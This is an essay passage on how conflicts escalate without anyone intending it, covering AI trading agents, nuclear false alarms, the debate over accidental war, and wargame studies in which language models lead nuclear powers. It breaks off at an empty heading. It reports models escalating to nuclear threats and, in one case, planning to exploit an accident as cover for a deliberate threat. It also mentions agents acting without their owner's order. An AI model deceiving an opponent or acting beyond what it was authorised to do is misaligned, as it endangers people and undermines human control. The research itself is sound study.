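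People also had time to step in on Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker found no bot fight that Wikipedia's editors had not already discovered and resolved, though one took more than two years. On 6 May 2010, the worst of the fall was over within minutes. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene, and the futures market was nearly that tightly coupled that afternoon.

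### Has AI trading caused a crash yet?

Central banks have become more worried about AI agents in markets, though mostly about what the agents might do later. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. MNI's Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall named herding as a potential danger. By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In its own assessment later that month, the committee considered agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over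 autonomous financial AI*).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had raised a similar concern in June that agents reacting in unison would make market stress worse (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is studying whether agents herd, together with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). They are also looking at market-wide emergency stops.

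Breeden's scenario involves correlated behaviour. The programs in the 2010 crash followed quite different rules, so the crash provides little evidence of how likely that scenario is. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes Wharton School research on something closer to the 2010 loop. It reports that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

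Other official warnings about AI concern different dangers. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists high share valuations, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity among the worries of international, American and Canadian regulators. AI companies' shares could fall sharply even if no AI agent traded them.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a market break that investigators have traced to interacting AI agents, and none of these warnings, as reported, rests on one. In *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (OECD, 2026), the OECD's monitor of AI incidents treats the harm Breeden warned of as one that could plausibly occur. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because one would be hard to recognise. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used identify the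 accounts behind each trade, but not whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model made the decision.

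## How can a war start that neither side wants, and has one ever done so?

A war is much harder to undo than the crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices recovered within the hour, or a faulty Wikipedia bot, which volunteers could switch off. Since the 1950s, strategists have worked out several ways two governments that both prefer peace could end up fighting. Many historians and political scientists doubt that this has ever happened.

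### The fear of being struck first

A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. The economist Thomas Schelling used this scene to introduce the problem of nuclear surprise attack in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether such fears could build on each other even if both sides reason correctly. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

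The table shows the game with A's points first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, peace is the best outcome for both players, and A has no reason to strike if B is certain to wait. But suppose A thinks there is a chance *q* that B will strike. Waiting is then worth 3(1 − *q*) to A on average, and striking is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*. Striking pays more when

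2 − *q* > 3 − 3*q*, that is, when *q* > 1/2.

If the payoff for striking first rises from 2 to 2.8, A still slightly prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. But striking is now worth 2.8 − 1.8*q*, which exceeds 3 − 3*q* once *q* is above 1/6. A is no more aggressive than before, but a much smaller suspicion is enough to make it attack.

The advantage of striking first depends largely on whether a surprise attack can destroy the other side's means of hitting back. Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have only a 10% chance of surviving one. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, similarly argued that a state that can survive being cheated or attacked can wait to see what the other side does before responding, while a fragile one has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

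### Does fear feed on fear?

Schelling found that between players who calculate, the original danger of an attack either stays as it was or turns into certain war. It does not grow step by step as A fears B, B fears A's fear, and so on. Suppose each player has a known 20% chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. With the first set of payoffs, 20% is below the threshold of one half, and both players can see this, so neither has any further reason to worry. If B's chance is 80%, A strikes to forestall the attack, and B, knowing this, strikes too.

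The danger compounds only if each player responds to it by becoming more likely to attack, without deciding to. Frightened people may do this, but Schelling showed that a warning system can have the same effect. Such a system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that fears attack will want to miss fewer bombers, so it accepts more false alarms and becomes more likely to launch by mistake. The other side sees the increased danger and adjusts its own system in the same way.

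For example, suppose each side starts a crisis with a 2% chance of launching on a false alarm, and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of danger it sees from the other. Both settle at 4%. If each adds 0.9 of a point instead, both settle at 20%. The adjustments still die out because the loop gain, the product of the two slopes, is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below 1. Schelling's equations give this same condition for a stable balance, as in Richardson's arms race. But 20% is above one sixth, so with the higher payoff for striking first, each side now has reason to attack on purpose. Schelling's equations imply that sides which tune imperfect systems optimally stay short of this point, but sides following a rule of thumb like this one might not.

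Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them is hard to enforce. The danger depends partly on how long each side would wait to be sure before acting, and the other side cannot inspect that.

### When firmness calms and when it inflames

A government that sees a rival arming has to decide whether to stand firm or give way. This is hard because many of the ways a state can protect itself make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. Governments also sometimes overlook the option of mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memo on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan considered the possibilities that only Britain would build one, that only Russia would, or that both would, but left out the possibility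 that neither would.

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasted two accounts of how such rivalries lead to war. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them. In the spiral model, one side punishes the other, hoping it will behave better. The other side, angry or frightened, becomes more hostile, and the first concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions, also hoping for better behaviour. The other side takes them as weakness, demands more, and ignores later threats that turn out to be serious. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) gives the German naval build-up before 1914 as an example of the spiral model and the Munich agreement of 1938 as an example of the deterrence model.

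The same firm response can have opposite effects because a threat both lowers what the other side can hope to gain by attacking and raises its estimate of the chance that it will be attacked itself. A government looking for easy gains pays more attention to the smaller gain, while one that wants to be left alone is likely to notice the greater risk of attack, which in Schelling's game means a higher *q*.

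Firmness is therefore safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor. According to the handout, some aggressors forget their own past aggression, and threatening them may be riskier than giving way. Concessions are more dangerous when the other side is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when what it gains would help it take more.

In practice, neither government can be sure what the other wants. According to the handout, governments also tend to underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. They then mistake hostility that they provoked for malice. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on spirals make an exception for a state that bullies another on purpose. It knows that it is doing harm, so the other's reaction surprises it less, and the spiral may be slower or fail to start.

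### Wars that spread to nuclear weapons

The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that a major conventional war could become nuclear even if neither side planned it, by pushing leaders towards decisions that they "neither intend nor wish to make". He focused on NATO's northern flank, where the Soviet Union based many of the submarines that carried its nuclear missiles. Western navies hunting Soviet attack submarines there could have sunk missile submarines as well, or seemed to be trying to. A Soviet commander could not have told from these losses whether NATO was protecting its shipping or preparing to disarm the Soviet Union.

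The problem is worse when the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Carnegie Endowment (2018) considered a war in which American defences were shooting down Russia's non-nuclear missiles. Russia might attack the American early-warning system just to get its missiles through. But the United States also relies on that system to detect a nuclear attack, and might think that Russia was about to launch one. Atlantic Council (2021) noted that if an aircraft or missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, the other side can't be sure which is on its way.

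This is inadvertent escalation in RAND's sense, and neither side has to be irrational or even unusually suspicious.

### Normal accidents and false alarms

All these mechanisms involve somebody misjudging an opponent, but a fault in the machinery can also cause a false warning. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways no designer foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, because they add parts that can fail or interact.

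In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the American nuclear forces. He found a long series of close calls and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than the rival theory, which held that well-run organisations can make dangerous technology very safe through backups, training and learning from mistakes. These forces had seemed a good case for the rival theory because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear explosion had ever occurred.

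One false alarm took place during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

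On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training tape had got into the live warning system. The tape simulated a realistic attack, so an officer looking only at the screens had little reason to doubt them.

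The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion, so we don't know how close the alarm came to starting a war.

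### The case against accidental war

None of these alarms led to war, and sceptics think accidents in general do not cause wars. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey examined wars from the seventeenth century onwards and found hardly any that could be called accidental. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, apply this finding to China and Taiwan. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. People died in both incidents, but war was never a serious prospect. Pottinger and Turpin believe that such a mishap can give a pretext to a government that already wants to fight, but cannot cause a war. They are arguing for a firmer American policy, however, and two peacetime incidents are weak evidence of what a collision would do at the height of a crisis.

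In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars that began as Schelling's model would predict, with one side striking first because it expected an imminent attack. He found only three among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, notes that many theories of deterrence and bargaining, as well as the spiral model, assume that a crisis can get out of control and become a war that nobody decided to start. If no war has ever started this way, these theories have a problem.

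Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and a good explanation must show why they failed to reach it. A spiral of fear, in which one state arms and another attacks because it is afraid, is not enough by itself, because it does not explain why the two states could not clear up the misunderstanding by talking.

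Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and war costs each side 15. Striking first is worth 60 − 15 = 45 on average, so both would prefer an even split. If that chance is 70%, striking first is worth 55, and no split can give both sides that much. A peaceful split becomes impossible when the advantage of striking first (here 70 − 30 = 40) exceeds the combined costs of war (30). Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that the advantage is rarely that large, which would explain why Reiter found so few cases.

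Fearon concludes that rational governments can still fight wars they would rather avoid. They may have secret information about their own strength and reasons to bluff about it, or they may be unable to make promises that the other side can trust. The burglar and the householder have both problems, and they also have no time to negotiate.

### What happened in 1914?

The First World War used to be the standard example of an accidental war, in which railway timetables and mobilisation plans forced governments into a conflict none of them wanted. Quackenbush reports that modern research instead traces it to deliberate choices. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows that historians still disagree about whose choices mattered most. Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed diplomacy, and finds that German, Russian and French leaders all considered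 whether it was better to fight now than later. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because Russia was growing stronger. He thinks France and Russia would have accepted peace, and that they mobilised only because they expected war within days. Schuker also places the main responsibility on Germany.

If Copeland is right, France and Russia behaved like Schelling's players, who prefer peace but prepare to fight once they think an attack is likely. But on his account the attack they feared was really coming, so one side did want the war.

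Leaders did misjudge what kind of war they were starting. Pottinger and Turpin emphasise that governments on both sides expected a short war and a victory. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) agrees about the expected length but finds conflicting evidence on how confident leaders were of winning. Germany also wrongly expected Britain to stay neutral. These errors make the war's outcome unintended, but not the decision to begin it.

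Trachtenberg's account also shows why the choice between "deliberate" and "accidental" can be too simple. In a crisis, the danger of war pushes each side to compromise, so each has a reason to let the danger grow and wait for the other to give way. Schelling called this brinkmanship and compared the brink to a curved slope on which anyone may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which one must choose to jump. If governments accept a one-in-twenty risk of war in each of twenty crises, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. RAND would class the escalation as deliberate, even though the governments chose only to risk war and hoped for peace every time.

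### How strong is the sceptics' evidence?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29% of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range from 19% to 33% depending on how they were classified. This is far more than Reiter's three in 67, or about 4%, but Lindley included preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it expects to be worse off later. The data did not show how soon the attacker expected trouble, and Lindley largely inferred the motive from who attacked whom, counting wars in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. Both figures can therefore be right, and together they suggest that states quite often start wars out of fear but seldom because they expect to be hit within days.

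Blainey's conclusion also depends on whose intention counts. In 1931, Japanese army officers seized the Chinese city of Mukden, and then the rest of Manchuria, without authorisation from Tokyo. According to Pottinger and Turpin, Blainey regarded this as a rare exception that barely qualified as an accidental war, presumably because the officers acted deliberately. RAND would count it as accidental escalation, like a lockout that an AI agent carries out without its owner's order.

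The historical record has gaps too. Jervis points out that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so we know little about how often governments misread each other without harm. The lack of an accidental nuclear war is also weak evidence that the risk was small. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for about 77 years. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 4% a year, it would have been about 4%. So the record is good evidence against a very high risk, but we can't use it to tell a 1% annual risk from one in a million. Schelling compared a government that comes through a crisis safely to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and has learned little about whether to play again.

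Near misses help to fill this gap, but they are hard to interpret. In the 1979 alarm, false data reached the command posts, but officers had another way to check it. The superpowers were not in a crisis that day. Officers might have found the same screens more convincing during one, when Schelling expected both human and mechanical errors to become more likely.

The sceptics' evidence concerns how wars begin and applies much less to how they grow. Once two sides are fighting, both have already decided to use force, and a single misread strike can widen the war without a new decision to start one. The British raid on Berlin in 1940 and China's entry into Korea both came in wars already under way. Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023) argues that the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation over Ukraine is serious and underrated, partly because Russia's command and warning systems are deteriorating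 and under attack. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a related trade-off, in which stronger conventional forces change the balance of power but also change how long a war lasts, and therefore the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange.

There may never have been a war that neither government chose to fight. There is much stronger evidence that wars and crises already under way have escalated unintentionally. This is also closer to what happens between AI agents, which are usually already working when they interfere with each other.

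### Which mechanisms need people?

Schelling's threshold requires only four payoffs and an estimate of what the other side will do. Two companies' agents would face the same calculation if each could revoke the other's access to a shared server and being locked out first did enough harm. Schelling described the warning system as a mechanical counterpart of nervousness. A security program that becomes more sensitive whenever a neighbouring program does would work the same way. Posen's mechanism requires an action that affects two things at once and an observer who can't tell which was the target, while Perrow's requires complexity and speed.

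The spiral model relies more on human nature. A program hasn't been raised on patriotic schoolbooks and has no pride to protect, but it can still mistake a reaction for unprovoked hostility if it keeps no record of how its own actions affected the other side. It could also learn to exploit concessions by repeating demands that had worked before, even if it had no concept of weakness. Brinkmanship requires a party that wants a concession and will accept a shared risk to get it, although an owner could give an agent such a goal.

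People matter most between an alarm and an attack. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, officers had time to doubt the warnings, and political leaders would still have had to decide how to respond. The rarity of accidental war is therefore evidence about systems in which someone with a great deal to lose had to approve the attack. An AI agent with permission to block accounts or cancel orders may act on an alarm without anyone's approval, so the number of false alarms is a better guide to its risk than the number of accidental wars. The damage would usually be far smaller and easier to reverse than in a war, which is also why owners are willing to give agents that permission.

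## Do AI systems make military crises more likely to escalate?

Armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and some are building it into weapons. A misread signal between these systems could do far more damage than a conflict between two companies' agents. In the worst case, programs on both sides escalate a clash before any commander can stop it. Analysts call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. Nobody has seen one happen, so the evidence consists of arguments, wargames and, more recently, simulations in which language models play the leaders of hostile states.

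### The flash-war argument

The argument's four premises are that machines act faster than people can follow, that each side struggles to interpret what the other's machines do, that governments give the machines authority before a crisis begins, and that nobody has tested how the two sides' machines behave together.

Speed is the best-known reason to think AI systems could make military crises escalate. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on AI and war, described to 80,000 Hours the pressure to go faster to keep up, and asked whether war could outrun human control as trading has. Whether a conflict grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which the fighting grows with each pass, but speed determines how long commanders have to intervene. If two programs answer each other's attacks with a gain of 1.2, the fighting grows tenfold in about 13 passes. They have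 about 13 hours to notice and step in if the passes are an hour apart, but only 13 seconds if they are a second apart.

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) focuses mainly on the difficulty of reading signals. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, and Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs, which two governments may place at different heights. One may regard its attack on a command centre as an ordinary conventional operation, while the government under attack sees the start of an attempt to disarm it. This is Posen's mechanism with less time to sort out the misunderstanding. Beliefs about the technology can also be wrong. Johnson says Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate figures.

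If a defence has to react within seconds, its commanders must decide beforehand what it may do. Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and a colleague suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, because people have less control over what follows. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. If so, the states with the most vulnerable forces would have the strongest reasons to automate.

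Because militaries keep their software secret, each can test its own only against a guess at the enemy's, and an agent that is stable when it interacts with one system may not be with another. Financial markets have rules for halting trading, but Scharre wrote in a 2018 article on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that the 2010 crash happened in a tightly regulated market, where programs should be easier to predict than in a war.

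The crash is good evidence that events can move too fast for people to manage. But researchers still disagree about how much of the fall came from programs reacting to each other, and a flash war would depend on such reactions.

### What could slow a war down

Physical weapons limit how fast a conflict can escalate. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and ships and troops take much longer, however quickly a program decides to send them. A government whose forces can survive a first strike gains little by responding before it lands. A flash war is therefore most plausible where attacks travel about as fast as decisions, as in cyberspace, or between forces already within close range. But a fast exchange in cyberspace could still spread to slower weapons. Johnson warns that a cyber attack on a nuclear state's command systems, even a mistaken one, could pressure its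 leaders to use their weapons before losing them.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). These commitments don't cover conventional or cyber weapons, or specify what information reaches the person who decides. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that even if a human gives the order, AI could contribute to a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

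Better information could instead calm a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns in sensor data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to decide. AI could also produce false alarms like the Soviet one of 1983. A more accurate warning system can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which eases the trade-off between them that Schelling described. But a frightened government might use all of the improvement to reduce missed attacks, and end up with as many false alarms as before.

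RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame with human players, set in a future where AI and autonomous systems were widespread. The players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had, and the machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys constructed five written scenarios to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis involving the United States. Wargames and scenarios like these can show how a flash war might begin, but not how likely one is.

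### Language models in command

Researchers can run many more war games with language models than with human players, who need to travel and rest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of countries in a simulated conflict. All five showed some form of escalation, which was hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of the explanations they generated involved deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

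That study could not show whether people would have done better. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their answers considerably. Both studies used models that are several generations old.

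Payne's study, from February 2026, is the most detailed test of how two models behave against each other over a long crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with better nuclear forces and the other with a larger army.

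In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal, announcing what it meant to do, and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a number but showed the models only the descriptions. The numbers included 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

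Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a side chose an action at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only that side knew the change was an accident, while its opponent saw the action and had to guess the intention behind it. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and 76% of games reached the level of a threat to destroy cities. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest move the models made was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. For actions at 450 or above, Payne's main text gives 18% and the appendix gives 14% (4 of 28).

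The outcome depended heavily on who played whom. The table shows three games from a scenario in which allies watched to see whether each side would stand firm.

| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and its copy | 125 | 40 |

GPT-5.2 never went above 250 in this scenario, which was enough to keep the peace with a copy of itself but not with Claude. Three games are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what we would expect if escalation depends on both sides' reaction rules. Testing GPT-5.2 only against its copy would have been misleadingly reassuring.

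### What a deadline changed

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached level 450 in only one of six games, counting the game against its copy twice, once for each side. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached level 450 in all eight. The median of its highest level per game rose from 175 to 900.

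The repeated prisoner's dilemma offers a simple explanation. Players keep cooperating only while another round is likely enough, and no round follows the last turn before a deadline. In one contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, wrote that it would have no chance to recover, and launched a tactical strike that won the game.

Opponents were slow to notice the change. In a game where each government was fighting for survival, GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini took this as evidence of bluffing and predicted another conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then raised the action by three rungs to an attack on cities.

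That was one of three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament. Another began when GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, one step below all-out war, and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about the fear of being struck first. In RAND's terms, GPT-5.2's use of tactical weapons was deliberate escalation, while both of its attacks on cities were accidental.

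After a smaller accident, a side had time to use its public statements to admit what had happened. But Payne quotes several cases where a model planned to exploit the confusion instead. In one, Claude reasoned that its own hidden accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent might think both were planned.

### How much of this came from the game?

The rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting used up military forces, but the rules did not count civilian deaths. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent also conceded, and it could not get a settlement in return. The models could not see the numbers behind the rules, but they saw the results of every turn. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat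 alarming", but a human player trying to win might not have made any either.

Several of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. According to the first-strike prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. This is Schelling's surprise-attack game with a very high payoff for striking, and a player who believes the prompt has little reason to wait.

The widely reported figure of 95% is also ambiguous. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear threats, while Payne's paper also gives 95% as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. The second figure covers every game that reached 450 or more. Since the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, a game could count as nuclear use without anyone firing a weapon.

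The accidents, which could only raise the level of an action, distort the comparison between models. Payne's table lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14% of its games, and at one point Payne describes it as willing to go that far, but it never chose to. Claude never reached all-out war, but this was partly luck. Its highest level was 850 in 10 of its 14 games, and an accident of two rungs from there would have led to all-out war.

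The finding that threats rarely worked also lacks a baseline. If opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear moves, we need to know how often they de-escalated after other moves before concluding that the threats failed or made things worse.

21 games is a small sample. The games with deadlines were also the ones with the scenarios about first strikes and the survival of the government, so higher stakes could explain some of GPT-5.2's change, as Payne acknowledges. The deadline probably still mattered, because Payne reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike scenario.

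Two findings hold up fairly well against these criticisms. The first is that a model that holds back in one setting may not do so in another, and its opponent may not predict the change. The reward for escalation was the same with and without a deadline, so it can't explain why the models behaved differently in the two cases. The second is that models can try to exploit an accident. The simulation imposed the accidents, but it didn't force the models to respond this way.

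Neither finding is evidence of how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between models produce data only about models. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also overstate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private meetings that leave no text to train on. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

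### The same question five times

In a study by Jensen and colleagues, experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about how far to escalate a crisis and the rest about building or limiting nuclear weapons. Each scenario had several versions that changed which country was making the decision. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options shuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

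In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

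The models often gave different answers when the same question was repeated. All five of a model's answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the nuclear share more than the wording did. Averaged over all eight models, the share was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Extra sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike added at most 8 percentage points, and made a significant difference for only three models. The gap between countries may not be a bias, because some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten to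 use nuclear weapons early, and a good adviser would know that.

The benchmark's options did not include consulting allies, asking for more information or making a conditional offer. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The benchmark also had no human answers for comparison. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark, warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

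### Why a calm answer can lead to a nuclear game

Part of the gap between under 2% in the benchmark and 95% in Payne's games comes from how each figure is counted. If each side has a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on any move, and each makes 40 moves, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. The same effect appears in Payne's data. The appendix counts 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had ended all 21 games at that level, adding 42 moves, the total would be at most 70 out of about 650, or 11%, although 95% of games contained at least one such move.

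The calculation treats each move as independent, but real moves are not. In a long game, each side's action changes the situation the other faces next, so a rare nuclear strike can make later strikes much more likely. Measuring where a series of steps leads requires a game, because a single answer shows only how often a model takes one step from a situation someone else has written.

Single answers are better than games for finding out why a model made a choice, because researchers can ask the same question many times and change one detail at a time. In a game, the model, its opponent, the rules and chance all affect the result, and 21 games are too few to separate their effects. A government that wants to know how an AI adviser would behave in a crisis needs both kinds of test.

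Changing the language of a prompt can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, but in one version the country was certain to win without it. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English, but in none of the 30 runs in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended one in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese.

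The language in which the model reasoned seems to have mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude which language to reason in, Claude launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Without the instruction to reason in English, the rate had been 40%, so that original figure was hardly stable. Touchent suggests that Claude launched less often in Japanese because Japanese texts link nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. Claude did mention moral consequences more often when reasoning in Japanese, although the prompt had not mentioned them, but Touchent could not check the explanation without access to the training data. Five models launched in most runs regardless of language.

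GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results varied widely. It hardly ever recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, and in Payne's games it held back until there was a deadline. In Touchent's test, it faced a defenceless rival in the final round and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. Calling the model cautious or aggressive makes little sense without specifying its goal, its opponent and how much time it has left.

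### Newer games and newer models

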